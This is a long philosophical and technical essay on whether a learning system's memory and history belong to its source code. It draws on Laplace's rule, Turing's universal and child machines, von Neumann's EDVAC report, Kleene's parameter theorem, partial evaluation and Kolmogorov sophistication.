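# Whether a mind's data and history count as part of its source code, and how far computing metaphors fit minds that learn

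## What code, data and memory mean, with a small learning program

A computer program is a set of instructions that determine what a machine does with each input. Many programs respond to the same input in the same way every time. A calculator, for example, always gets 4 when it adds 2 and 2. Other programs learn, which means that earlier inputs change how they respond to later ones. People and animals also learn, and since the mid-twentieth century scientists and philosophers have used the language of computing to describe them. In this language, a brain processes information, stores memories and perhaps runs a program.

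A learner's behavior depends partly on what it started with and partly on what has happened to it since, and it is not obvious whether its source code includes both or only what it started with. Alan Turing raised a version of this question in 1950, when he asked how the rules of a learning machine could change. Some philosophers argue that two agents with the same source code must choose alike, but this argument is hard to assess without knowing whether two agents with different memories can have the same source code.

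The term "source code" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it is the text that people write and edit to make a program. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes it as statements that a programmer creates with a text editor or a visual tool and saves in a file. A program called a compiler then turns that file into object code, the instructions that the processor carries out. This narrow sense has become harder to apply. According to the *Dictionnaire du Numérique* (2022), a French reference work, developers now have tools that produce programs for them, so a person need not have written the text of a program.

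In the wide sense, source code is a full description that determines how a system will behave, regardless of who or what produced it. The working conference Source Code Analysis and Manipulation, quoted in *SSRW Source Code*, defines it similarly as "any fully executable description of a software system". This includes machine code, which hardly anyone reads. Philosophers extend the term to systems that are not computers.

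Data are what a program reads or changes while it runs, as opposed to the instructions it follows. When someone writes a letter in a word processor, the word processor is the program and the letter is data. But the same string of symbols can be either. In *What is Software?*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1988) compares it to a key, which works as software when it opens a lock and as data when a locksmith copies it. He also imagines two sheets of paper, one with directions for copying a page and the other with directions for shredding a page. If a stranger is asked to apply the top sheet to the bottom one, the order of the sheets determines which text serves as instructions and which gets copied or shredded. Suber keeps the distinction between program and data, since at any given moment one sheet supplies the instructions and the other does not. But he treats the two terms as names for roles,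 and inspecting a pattern by itself will not reveal which role it has.

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions it receives as data. *SICP Study* quotes a textbook passage that describes it as a machine that takes in a description of another machine and emulates it. A person who types a line into an interpreter thinks of the line as a program, but to the interpreter it is input. The weights of a neural network can also be seen as either code or data. The network turns inputs into answers through long chains of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts and that determine the answers. People write the fairly short program that does the arithmetic, but nobody writes the weights by hand, and whether they count as code is disputed.

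### A program that predicts the next bit

A very small learner is enough to show where the difficulty lies. The program receives bits, each a 0 or a 1, one at a time. It keeps two numbers, the bits seen so far and the ones among them, and after each bit it gives a probability that the next will be a 1:

(ones seen + 1) / (bits seen + 2)

Before any bits arrive the answer is 1/2.

The rule goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he wrote that if an event has happened on all n occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). He took recorded history to reach back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule suits someone who has only the record of events, and Laplace added that anyone who understands why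 the sun rises should bet at far longer odds.

The derivation assumes that each bit is a 1 with some fixed but unknown probability θ, and that before any evidence every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A particular sequence of n bits containing s ones then has probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s). The average of θ, weighted by that expression, is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The expression depends on how many ones and zeros there are but not on their order, so the program needs only two counters.

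Two running copies of the program, which programmers call instances, can give different answers. Copy A has received 8 ones in 10 bits, so it calculates the probability of a 1 as 9/12, or 0.75. Copy B has received 2 ones in 10 bits, so it calculates 3/12, or 0.25. The program's text is identical in both, so someone who understood it perfectly but knew nothing else could not say which answer either copy would give.

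One could try to repair this by writing A's experience into its text. The crudest way is to replace A with the one-line program "answer 0.75", which matches A's current answer exactly but can't learn from new bits. After one more 1, A has seen 9 ones in 11 bits and answers 10/13, about 0.77, while the replacement still answers 0.75. After nine further ones, A answers 19/22, about 0.86, and the replacement still answers 0.75.

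Programmers know this mistake in other forms. *Assignment and Local State*, a section of Abelson and Sussman's programming textbook, compares two procedures that both start from the number 25. One always subtracts from 25, so taking away 20 gives 5 and then taking away 10 gives 15. The other keeps a running balance, so the same two requests give 5 and then −5. A reader can work out every result of the first procedure by replacing "balance" with 25. The same substitution gives wrong results for the second, because "balance" there names a place whose contents change.

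The original program can replace A if its counters start at 8 and 10 instead of 0 and 0. It will then do what A does on every sequence of bits that could follow. So a full description of A from this moment on needs the updating rule and the two counts, but not the order in which the ten bits came.

### What the past leaves behind

The history of a system is the sequence of inputs and events that brought it to its present condition. Its state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. A's history is ten bits in a certain order, and its state, given the rule, is the pair 8 and 10. Similarly, a bank account's history is a list of deposits and withdrawals, and its state is the balance. Abelson and Sussman use this example to explain that an object has state if its history influences its behaviour, and that a few numbers can often capture all of that influence.

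A predictor's state can hold much less information than its history. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten bits leave the predictor in one of only 11 states, and 45 of those sequences lead to A's state. A's ten bits may have begun or ended with eight ones, and nothing A does afterwards will show which. The word "memory" hides this loss, because A has a memory in the sense that its past affects its answers, but not in the sense of a record that someone could consult to find the third bit.

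Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (1999) gives an exact criterion for deciding which histories of a random process belong to the same state. Two histories do if and only if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that may follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield build these groups in stages. They first put together histories that lead to the same probabilities for the next observation, then split any group whose histories lead to different probabilities for the next two, and so on without limit.

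The criterion also applies to the predictor if "everything that may follow" means its answers to every possible continuation. Two copies can then give the same answer now and still be in different states. After 24 zeros in a row, copy A has seen 8 ones in 34 bits and answers 9/36, or 0.25, as B does. A single further 1 moves B to 4/13, about 0.31, but A only to 10/37, about 0.27, because A has seen more bits. The predictor therefore needs both counters.

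The claim that a learner's past is part of its code can therefore mean two things. If "past" means history, two predictors that saw the same ten bits in different orders have different code, even though they will never behave differently. If it means state, they have the same code. One can also describe A by giving the program and all ten bits and then replaying them, which works but includes more information than necessary.

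How much of its data a learner can forget depends on its rule. A predictor might keep separate tallies of what has followed 0s and what has followed 1s. In 0101010101, a 1 has been followed by a 0 four times and never by a 1. If the predictor adds one to the count and two to the total, as Laplace's rule does, it gives a 1 as the next bit a probability of 1/6. After 0000011111, it gives 5/6. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 in both cases. The tallying predictor has to store the last bit and the separate tallies, so its state preserves some of the sequence's order. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on binary sequences of this sort and found that even a single-layer Mamba network learned to match the tallying rule closely. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and it stores what it needs from the sequence so far in a separate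 block of numbers that it updates at each bit.

Language models, the neural networks that produce text, also learn from coin flips in their context, the text a model is given when it answers. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave several models 100 flips, the first fifty from a coin that favours heads three to one and the rest from a coin that favours tails three to one. The predictions shifted with the evidence while the weights stayed the same. A rule that shrinks the old tallies a little at every step, so that recent flips count for more, fitted the shift much better than plain counting, which fitted poorly, and in some cases the fit was almost perfect. Under such a rule, the order of even two flips matters. If the tallies start at 1 and 1 and are halved before each new flip is added (a far stronger discount than the models showed),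 heads then tails gives a probability of 0.375 for heads, and tails then heads gives 0.625.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with Laplace's rule. The smaller models tended to stay too close to one half, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The same flips could also produce visibly different predictions depending on whether they arrived in one block or one per turn of a conversation, where the model's own earlier replies stay in the context too. The two counts are therefore not the whole state of such a model. The difference was smaller in larger models, so it may well be slight in the much stronger models of late 2026, which the paper did not test.

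### Four reasons to ask what a system's code is

O'Reilly's *Source Code Characterization*, a chapter on measuring software, allows that the definition of source code can vary with one's needs. For a system that learns, at least four needs are worth distinguishing: predicting, copying, inspecting and changing it. Each may require a different definition.

The number 0.75 is enough to predict A's next answer, but predicting its answers to every possible run of later bits requires the rule and the counts.

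Someone who copies only the program's text gets an untrained predictor that answers 1/2. If they copy the counts as well, the copy will do whatever A would do on the same bits. It is still a separate predictor, and its counts will differ from A's as soon as one of them receives a bit that the other does not. Abelson and Sussman illustrate this with Peter and Paul, who may each have an account with $100 in it or share a joint account holding $100. The balances look the same in both cases, but Paul can find out which arrangement they have by checking his balance after Peter withdraws some money.

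The history was useless for prediction, but it may matter to an auditor who wants to know why A favours ones. The text shows how bits affect the answer, and the counts show that most of the bits were ones. Neither shows whether the ten bits came from a fair source or from somebody who wanted A to favour ones. To find that out, the auditor needs a log of the inputs.

If source code is defined by how people modify a program, the definition depends on their habits. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as the form of a work that people prefer for making modifications. *What is source code?* defends this definition against the simpler one, which counts any form that one can reasonably modify, because a determined person can edit even a compiled file. A contributor to the discussion page *What Is The Source Code* argues that text generated by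 a tool is not source code, however readable, because the programmer works on something else. Another replies that in practice maintainers do work on the generated text.

An engineer can bring predictor A's answer down from 0.75 to 0.25 in three ways. She can overwrite its count of ones with a 2, which affects only A. She can rewrite the rule, which affects every copy that runs the new text. Or she can edit nothing and send A 24 zeros. In the narrow sense of source code, only rewriting the rule changes it. In the wide sense, whether the zeros change it depends on when the description starts. A description that starts before A's first bit already covers what A will do after 24 zeros, while one that starts today has to list the new counts.

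## The first stored-program machines and Turing's learning machine, 1936–1950

When a bit predictor runs on an ordinary computer, its rule and its counts sit in the same memory, both as strings of bits. The English mathematician Alan Turing worked out how one machine could hold another machine's rules in this way before anyone had built an electronic computer. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to prove that no mechanical method can decide every question of a certain kind about logical statements. He needed an exact definition of a mechanical method, so he modelled one on a person calculating with pencil and paper and called it an automatic machine. The logician Alonzo Church introduced the name Turing machine in a review of the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

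A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and can be in any of a finite number of conditions. It scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine what it does next: it may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and go into another condition. A table lists these rules. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each, and its table has four lines. In condition 1, on a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into condition 2. In condition 2, it moves right and goes into condition 3. In condition 3, it prints 1, moves right and goes into condition 4. In condition 4, it moves right and returns to condition 1. The table is the machine's program, and the machine's state consists of its condition, its position on the tape and everything written on the tape.

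Turing then turned such tables into text. He wrote condition 1 as DA, condition 2 as DAA and so on. A blank became D, the symbol 0 became DC and the symbol 1 became DCC, while R stood for a move to the right. The first line of the example is DADDCRDAA, which means that in condition 1 (DA), on a blank (D), the machine prints 0 (DC), moves right (R) and goes into condition 2 (DAA). He then replaced each letter, and the semicolon that ends each line, with its own digit, so the whole machine became the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

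That number fixes everything the machine will do when it starts on a blank tape, but one behaviour can have many source codes, in the wide sense of the term. Turing added a fifth line to the table for the case where the machine reads a 0 in condition 1, which never happens. This lengthened the number from 47 digits to 58 but did not change the output.

### A machine that reads another machine's table

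Turing's universal machine can do the work of any other machine of this kind. Its tape begins with the coded table of some machine M, followed by a double colon. The universal machine writes M's starting condition after the double colon, then repeats one cycle.

1. In its latest record of M, it marks M's condition and the symbol that M is scanning.
2. It searches M's table, from the last line backwards, for the line that begins with the same condition and symbol. It compares them letter by letter.
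3. It marks the rest of that line, which gives the symbol to print, the move and the next condition.
4. If the line calls for a new 0 or 1, it prints that digit at the end of the tape as output.
5. It writes out a fresh record of M's tape and condition with the change made, erases its marks and starts again.

If M is the alternating machine, the first cycle finds the line DADDCRDAA, prints a 0 and records M as being in condition 2.

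The table would be M's program if someone built M as a separate machine, but the universal machine uses the same table as data, a string of letters to compare and copy. The universal machine also has its own table, which is not on its tape and never changes. One could code that table too and put it on the tape of a second universal machine. Some table always has to be built in, but it need not be the one for the computation we want to run.

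The double colon separates M's table, on the left, from the records of M's state, on the right, but what counts as program and what counts as state depends on how somebody chose to describe M. The universal machine adds and erases marks in the table without changing its letters, and it adds to the records with every cycle. Turing's 1936 machines take no input, but with a small extension M could be the bit predictor, with its updating rule on the left and its counts on the right. One could equally describe a machine whose table already contains the counts 8 and 10. Mathematicians soon proved that fixed data can always be moved into a program in this way.

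### Von Neumann's report on the EDVAC

The ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, was built at the University of Pennsylvania and finished in 1945. Its operators set up each problem with cables and switches. Its rewritable electronic memory held only 200 decimal digits but used 11,000 of the machine's nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes. Before the ENIAC was finished, the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the team, wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for a successor. Historians still argue over how much of the plan came from the ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly.

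In the *First Draft*, von Neumann called the instructions "code", the place that held them "memory" and the main parts of the machine "organs". The word "program" does not appear. Haigh, Priestley and Rope remark in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014) that a reader who knew only this document would be more likely to call its main idea "remembered code" than "stored program". Von Neumann also described the machine's circuits with symbols for idealised nerve cells, which he took from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

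Computing thus took the word "memory" from talk about people, so anyone who later compared human memory with a computer's was comparing it with something already named after it. Turing preferred the word "store". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) likened the store first to the paper used by a human computer, a person who calculates by fixed rules. The human computer's paper includes both the sheets for rough work and the book of rules. Part of the store corresponds to memory only so far as the person calculates in their head. Turing then admitted that the rule book was a convenient fiction, because real human computers remember what they have to do.

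A number on paper stays unchanged until someone erases it, and engineers wanted computer memory to do the same. But the word "memory" can also cover effects of the past that leave no such record, as in the bit predictor.

Von Neumann wrote that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ", with code and numbers in the same equipment. He expected his problems to need a very large memory for numbers and little room for code, so using one mechanism for both would make the machine simpler. Eckert pointed out in a 1946 lecture that the proportion of instructions to numbers varies from problem to problem, so a shared memory saves the designer from having to guess it in advance.

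The *First Draft*, however, kept code and data partly separate. Each word of memory had 32 bits, and one of these marked the word as code or as data. The machine could replace the whole contents of a data word, but in an instruction it could replace only the address field, the 13 bits that specify a place in memory. Suppose an instruction adds the number at address 100 to a running total. The program can change it to add the number at 101, then the one at 102, and so on through a table, but it cannot turn the addition into a subtraction. EDVAC programs had to change addresses to end a loop or choose between two courses of action, because von Neumann had provided no special instructions for either.

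The tag bit marked a word as a number or an instruction. Inspecting the other 31 bits could not settle this because they might make sense as both, much as either of Suber's two sheets of paper could be the directions or the page to copy. The tag was a weaker barrier between numbers and instructions than it may seem. A jump instruction also contains an address, and changing that address changes which instructions run next. A program could therefore alter its own course a good deal without altering any operation.

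### How free mixing became the common story

Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, disputes the view, found in many histories, that the interchangeability of programs and data defines the modern computer and comes from Turing's universal machine. Haigh points out that von Neumann specifically forbade unrestricted changes to code, and that the people building computers in the 1940s seldom referred to Turing's theory. The earliest use of "stored program" that Haigh and colleagues could find dates from 1949, at IBM. Nathaniel Rochester's team had a machine that could take instructions either from a plugboard, which held up to 60, or from an electronic memory, and they needed a name for the second kind. Stored programs became associated with the universal machine as theoretical computer science developed in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

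The common story has some basis. In 1947 Mauchly named the ability to store and modify instructions as one of the three features that mattered most for preparing problems on EDVAC-type machines. Von Neumann's group dropped the restriction on overwriting instructions in its next design. Von Neumann also knew Turing's paper. In lectures he wrote in the second half of 1945, he explained the universal machine clearly, but added that the analogy with a real computer breaks down because nobody can wait forever for an answer.

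*Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* supports its case for Turing with his design for the ACE, which included detailed circuits, specimen programs and a cost estimate, whereas von Neumann's report had little on electronics or programming. This is a good argument for Turing's importance as a computer designer, but it can't show that the EDVAC's shared memory came from him, because his ACE proposal refers to von Neumann's report and so came after it.

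Self-modifying programs soon became less useful because the first working machines had instructions for conditional jumps, and the Manchester Mark 1 added a register for stepping through tables. Programmers came to regard self-modifying code as bad practice. The practice of treating code as data survives mainly in software that handles other software, such as a loader, which copies a program into memory as data before the machine runs it. The stored-program computer's designers put code and data in one memory to save equipment, and at first they marked which was which. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that the stored-program computer abolished the difference between code and data.

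### Turing's child machine

Turing was interested in what a machine could become through changes to its store. His 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, defines "unorganised machines" and suggests that the cortex of a human infant is one. He described how to educate simple ones with rewards and punishments, and in one case he continued until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE.

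In the same report he distinguished "screwdriver interference", in which somebody replaces a machine's parts, from "paper interference", in which somebody only gives the machine information that alters its behaviour. Turing argued that paper interference can be as useful as screwdriver interference for a universal machine, since a new description on the tape has the same effect as new parts. Sending the bit predictor 24 zeros is paper interference, but so is rewriting its rule, because neither replaces any parts. Turing's distinction therefore separates the hardware from everything else, and it groups a program's text with its experience.

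The 1950 paper is best known for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing guessed that a machine would need a store of about a billion binary digits to play well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he considered what produces an adult mind. He listed its initial state, say at birth, the education it has received, and other experience that nobody would call education. He suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult's directly.

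Turing wrote that a child's brain is "presumably" like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and added that he regarded mechanism and writing as "almost synonymous". The remark fits his description of the computer's store, which holds both the instructions and the working, so that one gives a computer a new mechanism by writing in its store. If that is right, a teacher who fills the blank sheets may be adding mechanism as well as facts, and education may extend the program in the wide sense of source code. But mechanism and writing are not fully synonymous, since the control, the part of the computer that makes sure it obeys its instructions in the right order, works as it does because of how engineers built it. Turing also treated the child program and its education as two separate problems, and he compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary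 material and the experimenter's changes to mutations. He hoped that the child's brain has little mechanism but offered no evidence for it.

Rewards and punishments could do only part of the teaching, because each one carries little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take orders in a language as well. In one version, the builder gives it a complete system of logical inference, and its store fills with propositions of different standing, such as conjectures, established facts and statements made on somebody's authority. Some are imperatives, which the machine is built to carry out as soon as it classes them as well established.

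Suppose the teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. It already stores the fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the imperative itself and starts the homework. The teacher's sentence came in as data, and a rule that was there from the beginning let it direct the machine.

Turing gave such imperatives a large role. A logical system permits many steps at each stage, and imperatives could settle which one to take. One of his examples forbids using a slower method when another has been proved quicker. The machine might get some imperatives from an authority and work out others by generalising from its experience. They are propositions within the system, not rules of inference. The fixed rules only keep the reasoning sound, while by his account the choices that imperatives govern separate "a brilliant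 and a footling reasoner".

### How the rules of a learning machine can change

Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical. A machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they cannot change over time. Yet a learning machine's rules do change. Turing agreed that the rules of operation are constant, but answered that learning changes rules of a "less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

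Turing did not explain the parallel, but presumably he meant that Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the Constitution, which governs how it does so, stays the same. The parallel is imperfect because Americans can also amend the Constitution, by a procedure it contains, whereas rules that already cover every change a machine might undergo would never need amending.

Turing's answer works well for the bit predictor. Its permanent rule is to update the two counts after each bit and calculate its answer from them. After 8 ones in 10 bits, copy A also follows a temporary rule, "answer 0.75", and a further 1 replaces this with "answer 10/13". The two rules don't contradict each other, because the temporary rule is what the permanent rule amounts to with those counts. Turing also held that learned processes never produce completely certain results, because if they did, the machine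 could not unlearn them. The predictor's answer likewise never reaches 0 or 1, and enough zeros will bring any answer down.

On this account copies A and B have the same rules, and their different experience lies outside those rules. This division depends on which machine one is describing, so it does not settle where the program ends. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer at about 2^165,000, nearly all of them due to the many ways of filling its store. If the store's contents are part of the computer's state, loading a new program only moves the computer from one state to another, and only the hardware's rules are permanent. The predictor's updating rule is then temporary too, because an engineer could overwrite it. If permanent rules were the test of source code, a payroll program and a chess program on the same computer would have the same source code.

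Turing had come close to this point in 1948, when he wrote that it is strictly nonsensical, though convenient, to speak of a machine changing its own instructions. He defined a machine by how each of its configurations leads to the next, and that relation cannot change over time.

One can also draw the line so that A's source code includes its data, since a description of A that starts today has to include its counts. Turing's account of prediction allows this. He imagined a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless somebody stops it with a lever. A table gives each new position from the previous one and the lever. The table covers every possible history without specifying which one took place, so to predict the wheel one must also know where it started.

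Turing's answer therefore removes the paradox without settling where the program ends. It shows that a learning machine has layers of rules, and that a rule can stay fixed while the layer above it changes, yet still be changed by the layer below. For the predictor, most people would say the program ends at the updating rule, which somebody wrote and which accounts for nearly all of what the predictor does. The 'end' is harder to place for the machine that does its homework, because learned imperatives determine how it reasons.

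The choice also affects how much a person can learn by reading the code. Turing observed that in ordinary computing the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Watching from outside might not help much either. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. The programmer could at least consult the text of that program, but someone who consulted the text of a child program could still not know what the adult machine would do, because the text contains none of the teaching.

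## Mathematical attempts to separate program from data, 1938–2026

Writing copy A's counts into its program took no insight into how the predictor works. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that one mechanical procedure can do the same for any program and any fixed input. Let [p](a, y) stand for the output of program p on the inputs a and y. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program s that takes the text of any p and any value a, always finishes, and produces the text of a new program s(p, a) such that

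[s(p, a)](y) = [p](a, y) for every y.

If p runs forever on a and y, the new program runs forever on y. Mathematicians call this the parameter theorem, or the s-m-n theorem, after a general version in which m inputs are built into the program and n stay open.

The proof is easy because s only has to write the program "take the input y, put a in front of it and run p on both", with the texts of p and a copied in. Since s never runs p, s finishes even when p would not.

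A universal machine does the opposite by taking any program as data. Together, the two results let anyone move the line between program and data in either direction without changing the output, so the output alone can't show where the line was.

Kleene's theorem applies equally to A's two counts and its ten bits, so it doesn't settle whether state or history belongs in the program.

### Partial evaluation

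The program that s writes is longer than p and no faster. In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described a more useful way to build data into a program, now known as partial evaluation. To specialise a general program to some fixed data, a second program, called a specialiser, carries out in advance every step that depends only on that data and writes the remaining steps out as a new program.

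Take a program that raises x to the power n. It starts with a result of 1. While n is above 0, it multiplies the result by x and subtracts 1 from n. Suppose n is always 3 and x is not yet available. The specialiser can test n and count it down, because those steps don't involve x. The test succeeds at 3, 2 and 1 and fails at 0. Each time it succeeds, the specialiser writes one multiplication into the new program, which comes out as

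cube(x) = x × x × x

once it has dropped the pointless multiplication by 1. For x = 5 both programs give 125, but the new one has no counter, test or loop. It doesn't contain the number 3 either. What was a piece of data is now the number of multiplication steps.

If x is fixed at 5 and n is open, the specialiser can simplify the program much less. The number of times the loop runs depends on n, so the specialiser has to keep the loop and can only replace x with 5.

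Futamura's best-known application was to interpreters. An interpreter has two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. Suppose the source program is "double, add 1" and its input is 7. The interpreter reads "double", looks up what that means and gets 14, then reads "add 1", looks that up and gets 15. Now fix the source program and leave the number open. All the reading and looking up depends only on the source program, so the specialiser does it in advance. What remains is (2 × number) + 1, written in the language of the interpreter. That is a compiled version of the source program, and it satisfies Kleene's equation with the interpreter as p and the source program as a:

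[compiled program](input) = [interpreter](source program, input).

The specialiser is itself a program with two inputs, so one can specialise it too. Fixing its first input as the interpreter and leaving the source program open gives a compiler for the interpreter's source language.

Specialisation turns the words "double, add 1" from data for the interpreter into part of a program, without changing the computation's results.

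The bit predictor works the same way. The general version takes two starting counts and a stream of later bits. Fix the counts at 8 and 10. If k of the next m bits are ones, A's answer is (8 + k + 1)/(10 + m + 2), and the specialiser can add up the numbers it already has:

(k + 9) / (m + 12)

The new program starts with k and m at 0, so it returns 9/12, or 0.75. After one more 1, it returns 10/13, as A does. Specialising copy B the same way gives (k + 3)/(m + 12). A and B had the same text and differed only in their data. Specialising them moved that difference into the text, and both new programs start with k and m at 0.

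### Static and dynamic values

Before a specialiser can start, someone has to specify which inputs are static, meaning known before the program runs, and which are dynamic, meaning not yet known. The specialiser then goes through the program and classes a value as static if it depends only on static values. When n is fixed in the power program, n and every test of n are static. The running result becomes dynamic at the first multiplication, because x is dynamic.

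The predictor's starting counts are static, but its current counts are dynamic because each bit changes them. Mistakenly classing the current counts as static would produce the program "answer 0.75", the replacement for A that could not learn. That program is wrong only if more bits are coming, and it describes A perfectly if an engineer switches off the updating.

So the program can include only what stays fixed over the period in question. For a single answer, the rule and both counts are fixed. Over a day of incoming bits, the rule is fixed but the counts vary. Over a year in which an engineer rewrites the rule twice, the rule varies too, and only the machinery that runs it can count as program. Turing's short-lived rules fit this, since "answer 0.75" is a rule for as long as the counts don't change.

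The period in which an input stays fixed can begin in the middle of a run. Vampire, a program that searches for logical proofs, often has to carry out one operation many times with one of its two inputs unchanged. It doesn't have that input until the search is under way, but it can then be worthwhile for the program to write a special routine for it.

The line between program and data is therefore relative to the period chosen and the way the system is described. It isn't arbitrary, because once those are set, which values change is a matter of fact. But the theory of specialisation doesn't specify the period, and for people the choice makes a large difference. For example, someone's native language counts as fixed over an afternoon, but not over the childhood in which they learn it.

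### Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication

Another approach uses the description itself to separate program from data, without considering how long each part stays fixed. It starts from a measure that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million repetitions of 01 have a low complexity, because a line or two of code will print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will print them.

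The value depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal machine that runs the programs, but only within limits. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is because one can write a single interpreter for V's language in U's language and put it in front of any program for V. For long enough strings, the interpreter's length hardly matters.

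Kolmogorov complexity counts all the information in a string, so noise gets the highest values. In their talk *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans compare kinds of television broadcast. Nobody would watch white noise for long, or a simple repeating pattern, which has low complexity. People watch faces, dialogue and plot twists, which are only partly predictable.

A two-part description keeps the predictable and unpredictable parts separate. It consists of a model, which is a program that captures the pattern, and the details that the model leaves open. Take these 32 bits:

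01010101 01110101 01010001 01010101

They are 01 repeated sixteen times, except that the 11th and 22nd bits are flipped. There are 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32, so 9 bits are enough to specify them. The table compares three descriptions. The model lengths are invented to keep the sums small, and would be longer in a real programming language.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
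|---|---|---|---|
| Any string: "some 32 bits" | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Pattern with errors: "01 repeated, two bits wrong" | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Exact copy: "this very string" | 25 | 0 | 25 |

In 1988 Moshe Koppel proposed to measure the program part of a string, which he called its sophistication. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2017), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define it as the least complexity of a function that gives a two-part description of the string that is shortest "within some precision". In symbols, with c for the precision, or slack:

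sophistication of x = the smallest |p| such that [p](d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

Suppose the 24 bits in the table are the shortest total and the slack is 1. The pattern with errors and the exact copy both qualify, and the pattern with errors has the smaller model, so the sophistication is 15. The repeating pattern counts as program and the positions of the errors count as data, which is surely how most people would divide them.

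Koppel also required p to finish on every input. Otherwise p could be a universal interpreter and d could be the shortest program for x. Every string would then have the same short program part, and everything that distinguished one string from another would count as data.

If sophistication worked, one could write out a learner's entire memory as one string and calculate how much of it is program. The calculation would not separate what people wrote from what the machine learned, because a learned regularity would count as program like any other regularity.

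### Objections to sophistication

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, doubt that any measure of this kind can be sound. They ask that changing the universal machine should affect the value only within strict limits, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity. They also ask that the value should have no fixed upper bound across all strings, and that it should not always equal the Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, since it would then add nothing.

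Some definitions fail because they measure a model by the length of its code on one particular machine. In their talk, Bloem and colleagues describe a universal machine that runs model number i only after reading 2^i zeros. Kolmogorov complexity on this machine differs from that on other universal machines only by a constant, because the shortest programs can start with a better interpreter and run everything else on it. But a model that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage on this machine than there is in the observable universe. Measuring each model by its own Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem.

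Even a constant difference between languages can cause trouble, as in the example of the 32 bits. Suppose another language needs 3 more bits for the pattern with errors and the same number as before for the other two models. The pattern with errors now totals 27 bits, so the exact copy is the shortest at 25, and with a slack of 1 the pattern no longer qualifies. The shortest total has risen by 1 bit, from 24 to 25, but the sophistication has jumped from 15 to 25, and the whole string now counts as program. The choice of slack causes just as much trouble. In the original language, raising the slack from 1 to 12 lets "some 32 bits" qualify as well, and the sophistication falls to 4.

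Bloem and colleagues prove that there are universal machines on which this happens to every string. They modify an ordinary machine to require a long run of zeros before every model outside a favoured group. The machine remains universal because the zeros add only a constant length. If the favoured models are exact copies, the program part of every string is its entire shortest description. This affects Kolmogorov's proposal and "effective complexity", a measure by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. If a definition permits a universal interpreter as a model and the machine favours it, the program part of every string is the same small constant.

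Koppel's rule that a model must always finish excludes universal interpreters, but Bloem and colleagues avoid this restriction with an interpreter that stops after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no practical computation would reach the limit. The rule permits this interpreter because it always finishes, and it gives the same result as an unlimited one for every string whose shortest program isn't extremely slow. On a suitable machine it becomes the model for all those strings, so the measure would count the collected works of Shakespeare as noise even if they were built into the source of a string.

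These machines are contrived, and one might reply that nobody would use them. I think the objection survives without them, however.

By Kleene's theorem, anyone with a good model and its details can build the details into the model, adding little or nothing to the total length. Exact copies therefore always come close to the shortest description, as the table's totals of 24 and 25 show. Because the totals are so close, a small change in the language may change which description is shortest.

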